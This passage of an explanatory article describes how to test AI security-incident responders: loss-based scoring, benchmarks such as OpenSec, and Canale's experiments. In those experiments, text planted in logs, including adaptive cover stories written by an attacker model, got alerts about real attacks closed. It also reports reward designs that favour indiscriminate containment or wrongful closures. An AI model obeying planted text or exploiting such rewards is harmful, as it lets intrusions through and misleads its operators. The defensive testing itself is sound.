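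The researchers then had each model list the answers it still considered possible before every move. When the evidence was insufficient and the model had just listed several possible answers, it still committed to one on 3% to 68% of such turns, depending on the model and task set. So models gave at least some of the early answers after correctly writing that the question was open.

For the payroll responder, this would mean reporting a 40% probability of an intrusion and then asking to wipe the server anyway. A company can guard against this by using ordinary software to compare the stated probability with the threshold for the action. This check would catch a responder that ignores its own estimate, but it wouldn't detect that the estimate itself is wrong.

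Asking the agent to reconsider helped less. When the harness rejected the first answer and prompted the agent to check its evidence, accuracy rose by 6 to 11 percentage points in the household tasks and by no more than 2 elsewhere. In the cups task and two similar ones, the agents usually repeated their answer without looking further.

The puzzles are very different from a security team's work. The models are far smaller than the ones in OpenSec, nobody plants false evidence, and every puzzle has one answer that the agent can find if it looks enough. Giving an answer also ends the game, so the agent has no equivalent of a hold.

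### Why models might act too soon

Barnes suggests two explanations for the wrong containments, though the OpenSec results don't directly test either. The first is that models have learned standard security playbooks and follow them regardless of the evidence. All eight models began in nearly the same way, by searching the logs and fetching an alert and an email. GPT-5.2 repeatedly isolated the machine the attacker would move to next and blocked harmless domains whose names suggested billing or human resources.

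That pattern looks like habit, but it could have other causes. The defender has only three ways to investigate, so similar openings are not surprising. Isolating the machine an intruder is likely to reach next can also be a reasonable precaution, although OpenSec counts it as a mistake. The instructions list every containment tool with usage examples, which may encourage the models to use them all. Running the same scenarios with different instructions, or with the usually suspected machine left out of the attack, would help separate these explanations.

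The second explanation is that developers train models to be helpful and don't reward them for holding back when they are unsure. Barnes speculates that Sonnet 4.5 held back more because Anthropic tells its Claude models to put safety first. But Anthropic also makes Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which contained something in every episode and had the two highest false positive rates.

Sin and colleagues came closest to testing the idea that training should reward restraint. When they rewarded their small models only for correct final answers, average accuracy fell slightly, probably because a lucky guess earned the same reward as a well-supported answer. When they rewarded the models for continuing while the evidence left several answers open, and for answering once it left only one, accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points. The models also almost stopped committing to an answer when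 the evidence was insufficient and their own notes listed several.

The improvement came from gathering more evidence before answering. With the same amount of evidence, the trained models were no more accurate than before. They also sometimes kept looking when it was useless. In the games they trained on, the share of episodes that ended with no answer rose from 7% to 19%. Almost all of these episodes were in Minesweeper, where the agents kept making moves that revealed little.

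## Testing a rule before relying on it

None of those tests used the payroll company's alerts or losses, so the company needs to test its own rule before it lets the responder start holds. The rule is the set of thresholds and limits that determine when the responder checks, isolates a server or closes an alert. The company needs to run the rule on staged attacks and on past alerts that it knows were real or false, then add up the losses that would have resulted from each decision.

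Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, already scored detectors by losses, combining a detector's error rates with the cost of each error into one expected cost. The company should set the losses before it sees any results, because otherwise the rule's designers could adjust them until their rule wins. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, avoided this by taking each machine's value from the outside party that had designed the network's functions.

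### Scoring 100 alerts

In a hypothetical set of 100 alerts like the one about the payroll server, 10 are real intrusions. The losses are again invented and in thousands of dollars. Isolating the server every time costs 100 × 6, or 600, while never acting costs 10 × 100, or 1,000.

Now suppose the responder runs one check on each of the 100 alerts and isolates the server if the result is positive. Each check adds 0.5 to the total loss and is right 90% of the time. The checks detect 9 of the 10 intrusions and wrongly flag 9 of the 90 harmless cases, so the responder isolates the server 18 times. The loss is 50 from the checks, 108 from the isolations and 100 from the missed intrusion, for a total of 258.

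The table compares this rule with two that use more checks. One always runs three checks and isolates the server if at least two are positive. The other runs two more checks only when the first is positive, and isolates the server unless both are negative. In the forgery columns, the forger controls every check on the affected cases.

| Rule | 10 real, no forgery | 10 real, forger makes 20 harmless cases test positive | 10 real, intruders make 5 intrusions test negative | 1 real, no forgery |
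|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Always isolate | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| One check | 258 | 366 | 681 | 125 |
| Always three checks | 251 | 368 | 708 | 175 |
| Two more checks after a positive | 241 | 376 | 655 | 88 |

The rule with the lowest total changes from each column to the next. When a forger fakes 20 positives, the one-check rule isolates the server 36 times instead of 18, which adds 108 to its total. The extra checks in the last rule don't help because they read the same forged channel. If they read a channel the forger couldn't reach, that rule's total would be 279 instead of 376.

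Forged reassurance does much more damage, because each intrusion it hides adds a loss of 100. All three checking rules then do worse than isolating the server every time. Even so, if the first and third columns were the only possibilities, the last rule would have a lower expected loss than always isolating unless the chance of the third was above about 87%.

When only one in 100 alerts is a real intrusion, the one-check rule leads to a larger total loss than doing nothing. Its checks add a loss of 50, and it isolates about ten harmless servers to catch one intrusion that would have caused a loss of 100. The last rule still does better than doing nothing because its extra checks clear most of those harmless servers.

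### Including alerts with no attack behind them

The one-check rule loses an average of 15.9 on each intrusion and 1.1 on each harmless case. If *R* of every 100 alerts are real, its total is therefore:

15.9 × *R* + 1.1 × (100 − *R*)

The one-check rule beats both never acting and always isolating when between about 1.3 and 33 alerts in 100 are attacks. The formula also means the test cases don't need the same mix of attacks and harmless cases as the alerts the company actually receives. The company can stage as many attacks as it needs, measure the average loss on attacks and harmless cases separately, and then combine the two averages using its own base rate. If it skipped that step and half of its test cases were attacks, the one-check rule's average loss would be 850, and always isolating would wrongly look better.

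A test with no harmless cases, such as OpenSec, can't provide the second average. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a set of 794 test cases built from 129 anonymised incident patterns, reports the two separately. Its agent detected 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. At those rates, if 10 of 100 alerts were real, an agent would pass on about 24 harmless alerts along with the 10 real ones. If only one were real, it would pass on about 26 harmless alerts with it.

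### How hard it can be to beat doing nothing

A comparison of rules should include never acting, an option that is easy to omit because it looks like a straw man. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) includes it as a "Null Detector", which costs nothing if no attack comes and a great deal if one does. The paper also shows that a much faster detector may save little money. In a simulation with twelve attacks, a detector that was six times faster than another lowered the total cost only from $12,340 to $12,260, because it used more data.

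Nyberg and colleagues found that doing nothing can be hard to beat even during an attack. They built a network of 37 virtual machines and ran an automated attacker against it for two hours at a time. The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. It received a penalty for the time each machine spent under the attacker's control or out of service because of the defender's own actions.

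One version of the attacker went for a payroll machine by the shortest path, while the other wandered more widely. In some runs, simulated staff sent emails and opened files, which set off false alerts. These are the average costs, where lower is better:

| Defender | Wide attack, no staff | Direct attack, no staff | Wide attack, with staff | Direct attack, with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 11,020 | 2,904 | 10,875 | 2,883 |
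| Acts on every alert | 11,586 | 4,721 | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned rule | 12,422 | 6,307 | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Learned rule, trained with false alerts | 7,779 | 3,214 | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | – | – | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Acting on every alert did worse overall than doing nothing in all four settings, even though it stopped most of the attack. The best learned rule did better than doing nothing against the wide attack but worse against the direct one, so testing it against only one attack would have given a misleading picture of how it handled the other.

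The result also depends on how heavily a compromised machine counts. Based on these averages, the best learned rule would start to beat doing nothing against the direct attack if compromises counted 1.25 times as much in runs without staff, or 3.4 times as much in runs with staff. The defenders also had no command for reversing an action, so a mistaken shutdown kept adding to the penalty until the run ended. A responder that could reverse its actions should do better.

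The human defenders did far better than any automated defender when staff were present, mainly because they avoided acting on false alerts. But only five people took part, three facing the direct attack and two facing the wide one.

### Running each case with and without forged evidence

The company should measure the effect of a forgery by running the same case twice, changing only the forged evidence. Canale (2026) did this in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, using a simulated company with 200 people, 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack. Two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4, read alerts and decided which analysts should see. Canale generated each simulated period from the same random seed with and without planted text, such as an order to classify the event as benign.

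The planted text had almost no effect. When Canale put it in every field the attacker could write to, Flash-Lite closed one attack because of the text and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of it. About 10% of verdicts flipped regardless of the text, so a few changed verdicts are weak evidence of its effect.

A company can measure the effect of added text alone by testing a third version of each case, with harmless text added to the same fields. Suppose that forged text makes the responder close 26 out of 200 attacks it had previously caught, and harmless text makes it close 20. The forgery then accounts for only about six of the closures. The company also needs to fix the other 20, but a better defence against forgery won't fix them.

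### Letting the forger adapt

Canale calls fixed strings like these "a weak test", because a real attacker can change the text when it fails. In a second experiment, the attacker was another language model, which wrote the planted text, received the verdict and tried again. Flash-Lite had closed 19 of the 46 attacks without planted text. Of the other 27, the attacker got 22% closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 had closed 4 of 28 without planted text. Of the other 24, the attacker got 17% closed on the first attempt and no more in the next three attempts.

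The text that worked was a cover story, similar to the false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted in logs. In one case, the attacker renamed a debugging program to claim that the reliability team had authorised it for an urgent fix.

Some of the attacker's success may have been luck, since it needed only one favourable verdict. If each new attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting the alert closed whatever the text said, eight attempts would succeed 57% of the time, almost exactly the rate Canale found. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the success, because the first attempt succeeded 22% of the time and some of the background flips were in the opposite direction. Giving harmless rewrites the same eight attempts would show how much of it was luck.

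Canale's attacker also saw every verdict, which an intruder may not be able to do. Most attempts made the model classify the activity as malicious, so an intruder who experimented this way on a live system would risk drawing attention.

For the payroll test, the company could give a tester a copy of the rule, access to the fields an intruder could write to, and a fixed number of attempts. The tester should try to make the agent close an alert about a real theft, isolate a harmless payroll run, and waste its verification budget. The company should score the rule on the tester's best attempts as well as the average.

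### Counting attacks rather than alerts

One attack can raise several alerts, so the share of alerts that a model gets right doesn't show how many attacks it misses. In Canale's first test, Flash-Lite closed about 90% of the false alarms. It also closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it part of an attack, which left 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected with no open alert. Gemini 4 left 12 of the 39 with no open alert.

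In Canale's final design, ordinary software sends the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close the rest only if it states at least 90% confidence. In three simulated periods, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack but missed no attacks, because each attack had another alert that stayed open. The adaptive forger also failed to hide any of the seven attacks it tried, for much the same reason.

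Those results were partly luck. On three new periods that Canale generated after settling the design, the model lost four attacks. The whole system found 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its detection rules, but only 17% of attacks of other types. A company should therefore withhold some cases, and some whole types of attack, from the people who set the thresholds. Canale built both the system and the simulated company, whose telemetry is unusually complete, so the figures may overstate how well the design works.

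The Brier score is one way to compare the responder's stated probabilities with what was true. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18, so one did no better than a constant 50%. Canale's fine-tuned small models stated 90% confidence in every answer because all their training examples did, so any confidence threshold was useless.

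Canale also compared automatic containment with having a person review every alert. Automatic containment stopped 17 attacks, typically after 8.9 minutes, while people stopped 32, typically after 28.7 minutes. If copying costs 10 an hour, the faster response saves about 3.3 on each attack it stops, or 56 in total. The 15 extra attacks it lets through would cost 1,500 at the payroll price. The automatic policy also closed any alert that the model classified as benign. A company might keep the speed and avoid much of this loss by letting the responder isolate servers but having people decide which alerts to close. Canale didn't test that combination, which would take more of the analysts' time than the automatic policy's six reviews a day, though perhaps less than the 76 under full review.

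### How a score can reward the wrong behaviour

A score that doesn't count a type of loss can favour a rule that causes that loss. OpenSec's reward gives 1 point for each correct containment and deducts 0.5 for each wrong one, with a cap on the penalty for each category of action. It also deducts 0.1 per step, but nothing for failing to contain the intruder.

Suppose an incident involves six machines, two of them compromised, and the penalty for mistakes is capped at 1 point (an invented figure). Isolating all six machines earns 2 points, loses 1 for the four mistakes, and loses 0.6 for the six steps, leaving 0.4. Without the cap it would score −0.6. Doing nothing scores 0 in this part of the reward, even if the intruder takes everything. So isolating every machine scores higher than doing nothing only because of the cap.

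Barnes acknowledges that a model can score well by using every containment action, and warns against using total reward to judge whether a model is fit for deployment. Of the four models in the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained a wrong target in the fewest episodes and had the lowest total reward, 2.37. GPT-5.2 contained a wrong target in nearly twice as many episodes and had a reward of 3.07. The total also includes points for identifying the attack correctly and resisting planted text, so containment alone may not explain the ranking.

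Barnes also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with this reward. After training, it contained at least one target in 75% of episodes and a wrong target in 70%, so nearly every episode in which it acted included a mistake. It contained a correct target in 47.5% of episodes and submitted its final report in only 25%. You would expect these results if the reward encouraged indiscriminate containment, but Barnes gives no figures for the model before training, so we can't tell whether the reward caused them.

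Canale's training reward had a different gap, because it favored closing some alerts that had a substantial chance of being attacks. It gave 1 point for closing a false alarm and took off 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to an analyst earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it wasn't. If the probability of an attack is *p*, closing the alert earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it to an analyst earns 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 40%. With the losses from the payroll example, closing is better than isolating the server only when *p* is below 6%.

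Before training with this reward, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it hadn't seen. After training, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. Canale suspects the 40% threshold caused the increase but couldn't confirm it. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger should have lowered the threshold to 15%, but wrongful closures fell in one run and rose slightly in another.

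A test can also mislead by penalising different errors equally. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes deducting 20 points whether containment is completely wrong or missing. For the payroll server, however, a missed intrusion costs about 17 times as much as a needless isolation. In *WOCI*, Quincozes, Quincozes and colleagues let each organisation set this ratio, which is a simple way to adapt a published test to its own losses.

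### How many cases are enough

Chance can strongly affect the results of a small test. In OpenSec, GPT-5.2 contained a wrong target in 33 of 40 episodes, which is compatible with a true rate of about 68% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 18 of 40, which gives a range of 31% to 60%. These ranges don't overlap, so the two models probably differ. GPT-5.2 Codex did so in 24 of 40, which gives a range of about 45% to 74%, and 40 episodes aren't enough to tell it apart from either.

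Losses are even noisier than error rates, because a few missed intrusions make up much of the total. In the 100-alert example, the one-check rule misses one intrusion in ten on average. But it has a 35% chance of missing none, for a total loss of about 164, and a 26% chance of missing two or more, for a total of at least about 352. A single run of 100 alerts therefore can't distinguish a rule with an average loss of 258 from one with an average loss of 241. Running both rules on the same cases helps, because easy and hard cases then affect both totals.

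A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out a high error rate. Canale's forger failed on all seven attacks, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 35%. A responder that caught all 40 intrusions in a test could still miss up to about 9% of them in service. To show that the responder misses fewer than 1%, the company would need to test it on about 380 intrusions without a miss. If 10% of the company's alerts are real, finding that many intrusions would require about 3,800 past alerts, so the company will have to stage most of the attacks. Near-copies of one attack don't count as separate cases.

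### What to record in a live trial

A rule that passes these tests can first run alongside the analysts, recording the actions it would take without being able to take them. The company can then let the rule place holds, within the limits on the list of permitted responses, and compare the results with the figures the company had assumed.

| What to record | What it tests |
|---|---|
| When each hold started and ended, and who ended it | Whether isolation really costs 6 |
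| Every action that someone undid, and why | The rate of needless isolation |
| Every undo that failed or needed another person | Whether the action is reversible in practice |
| Intrusions discovered after the responder closed the alert, and how much later | The rate and cost of misses |
| Each check, how long it took, and whether it changed the decision | The value of the checks and the size of the budget |
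| How long people took to answer | Whether a person can really answer within two hours |
| The stated probability at each decision | Whether that probability matches the outcomes |

Some actions will be undone even when the responder's probabilities are accurate. If it holds servers when it estimates a 40% probability that they are a threat, about 60% of them should turn out to be harmless and be released. If 90% turn out to be harmless, its probabilities are too high. A low number of undone actions can also be a bad sign, because it may mean that nobody checked the held servers.

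Some intruders go unnoticed for months, so a one-month trial will make the responder look safer than it is. Analysts can look for misses sooner by reviewing a random sample of closed alerts. But the one-check rule closes 82 of every 100 alerts, and only one of those 82 is a real intrusion, so a 10% sample would find it one time in ten. Staged attacks that the responder can't distinguish from real ones will show much faster how often it misses intrusions.

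The company should also decide beforehand which results would end the trial. One failure to reconnect the payroll server would be a good reason to stop, unlike one needless hold, because the case for letting the responder act early depends on being able to undo what it did.
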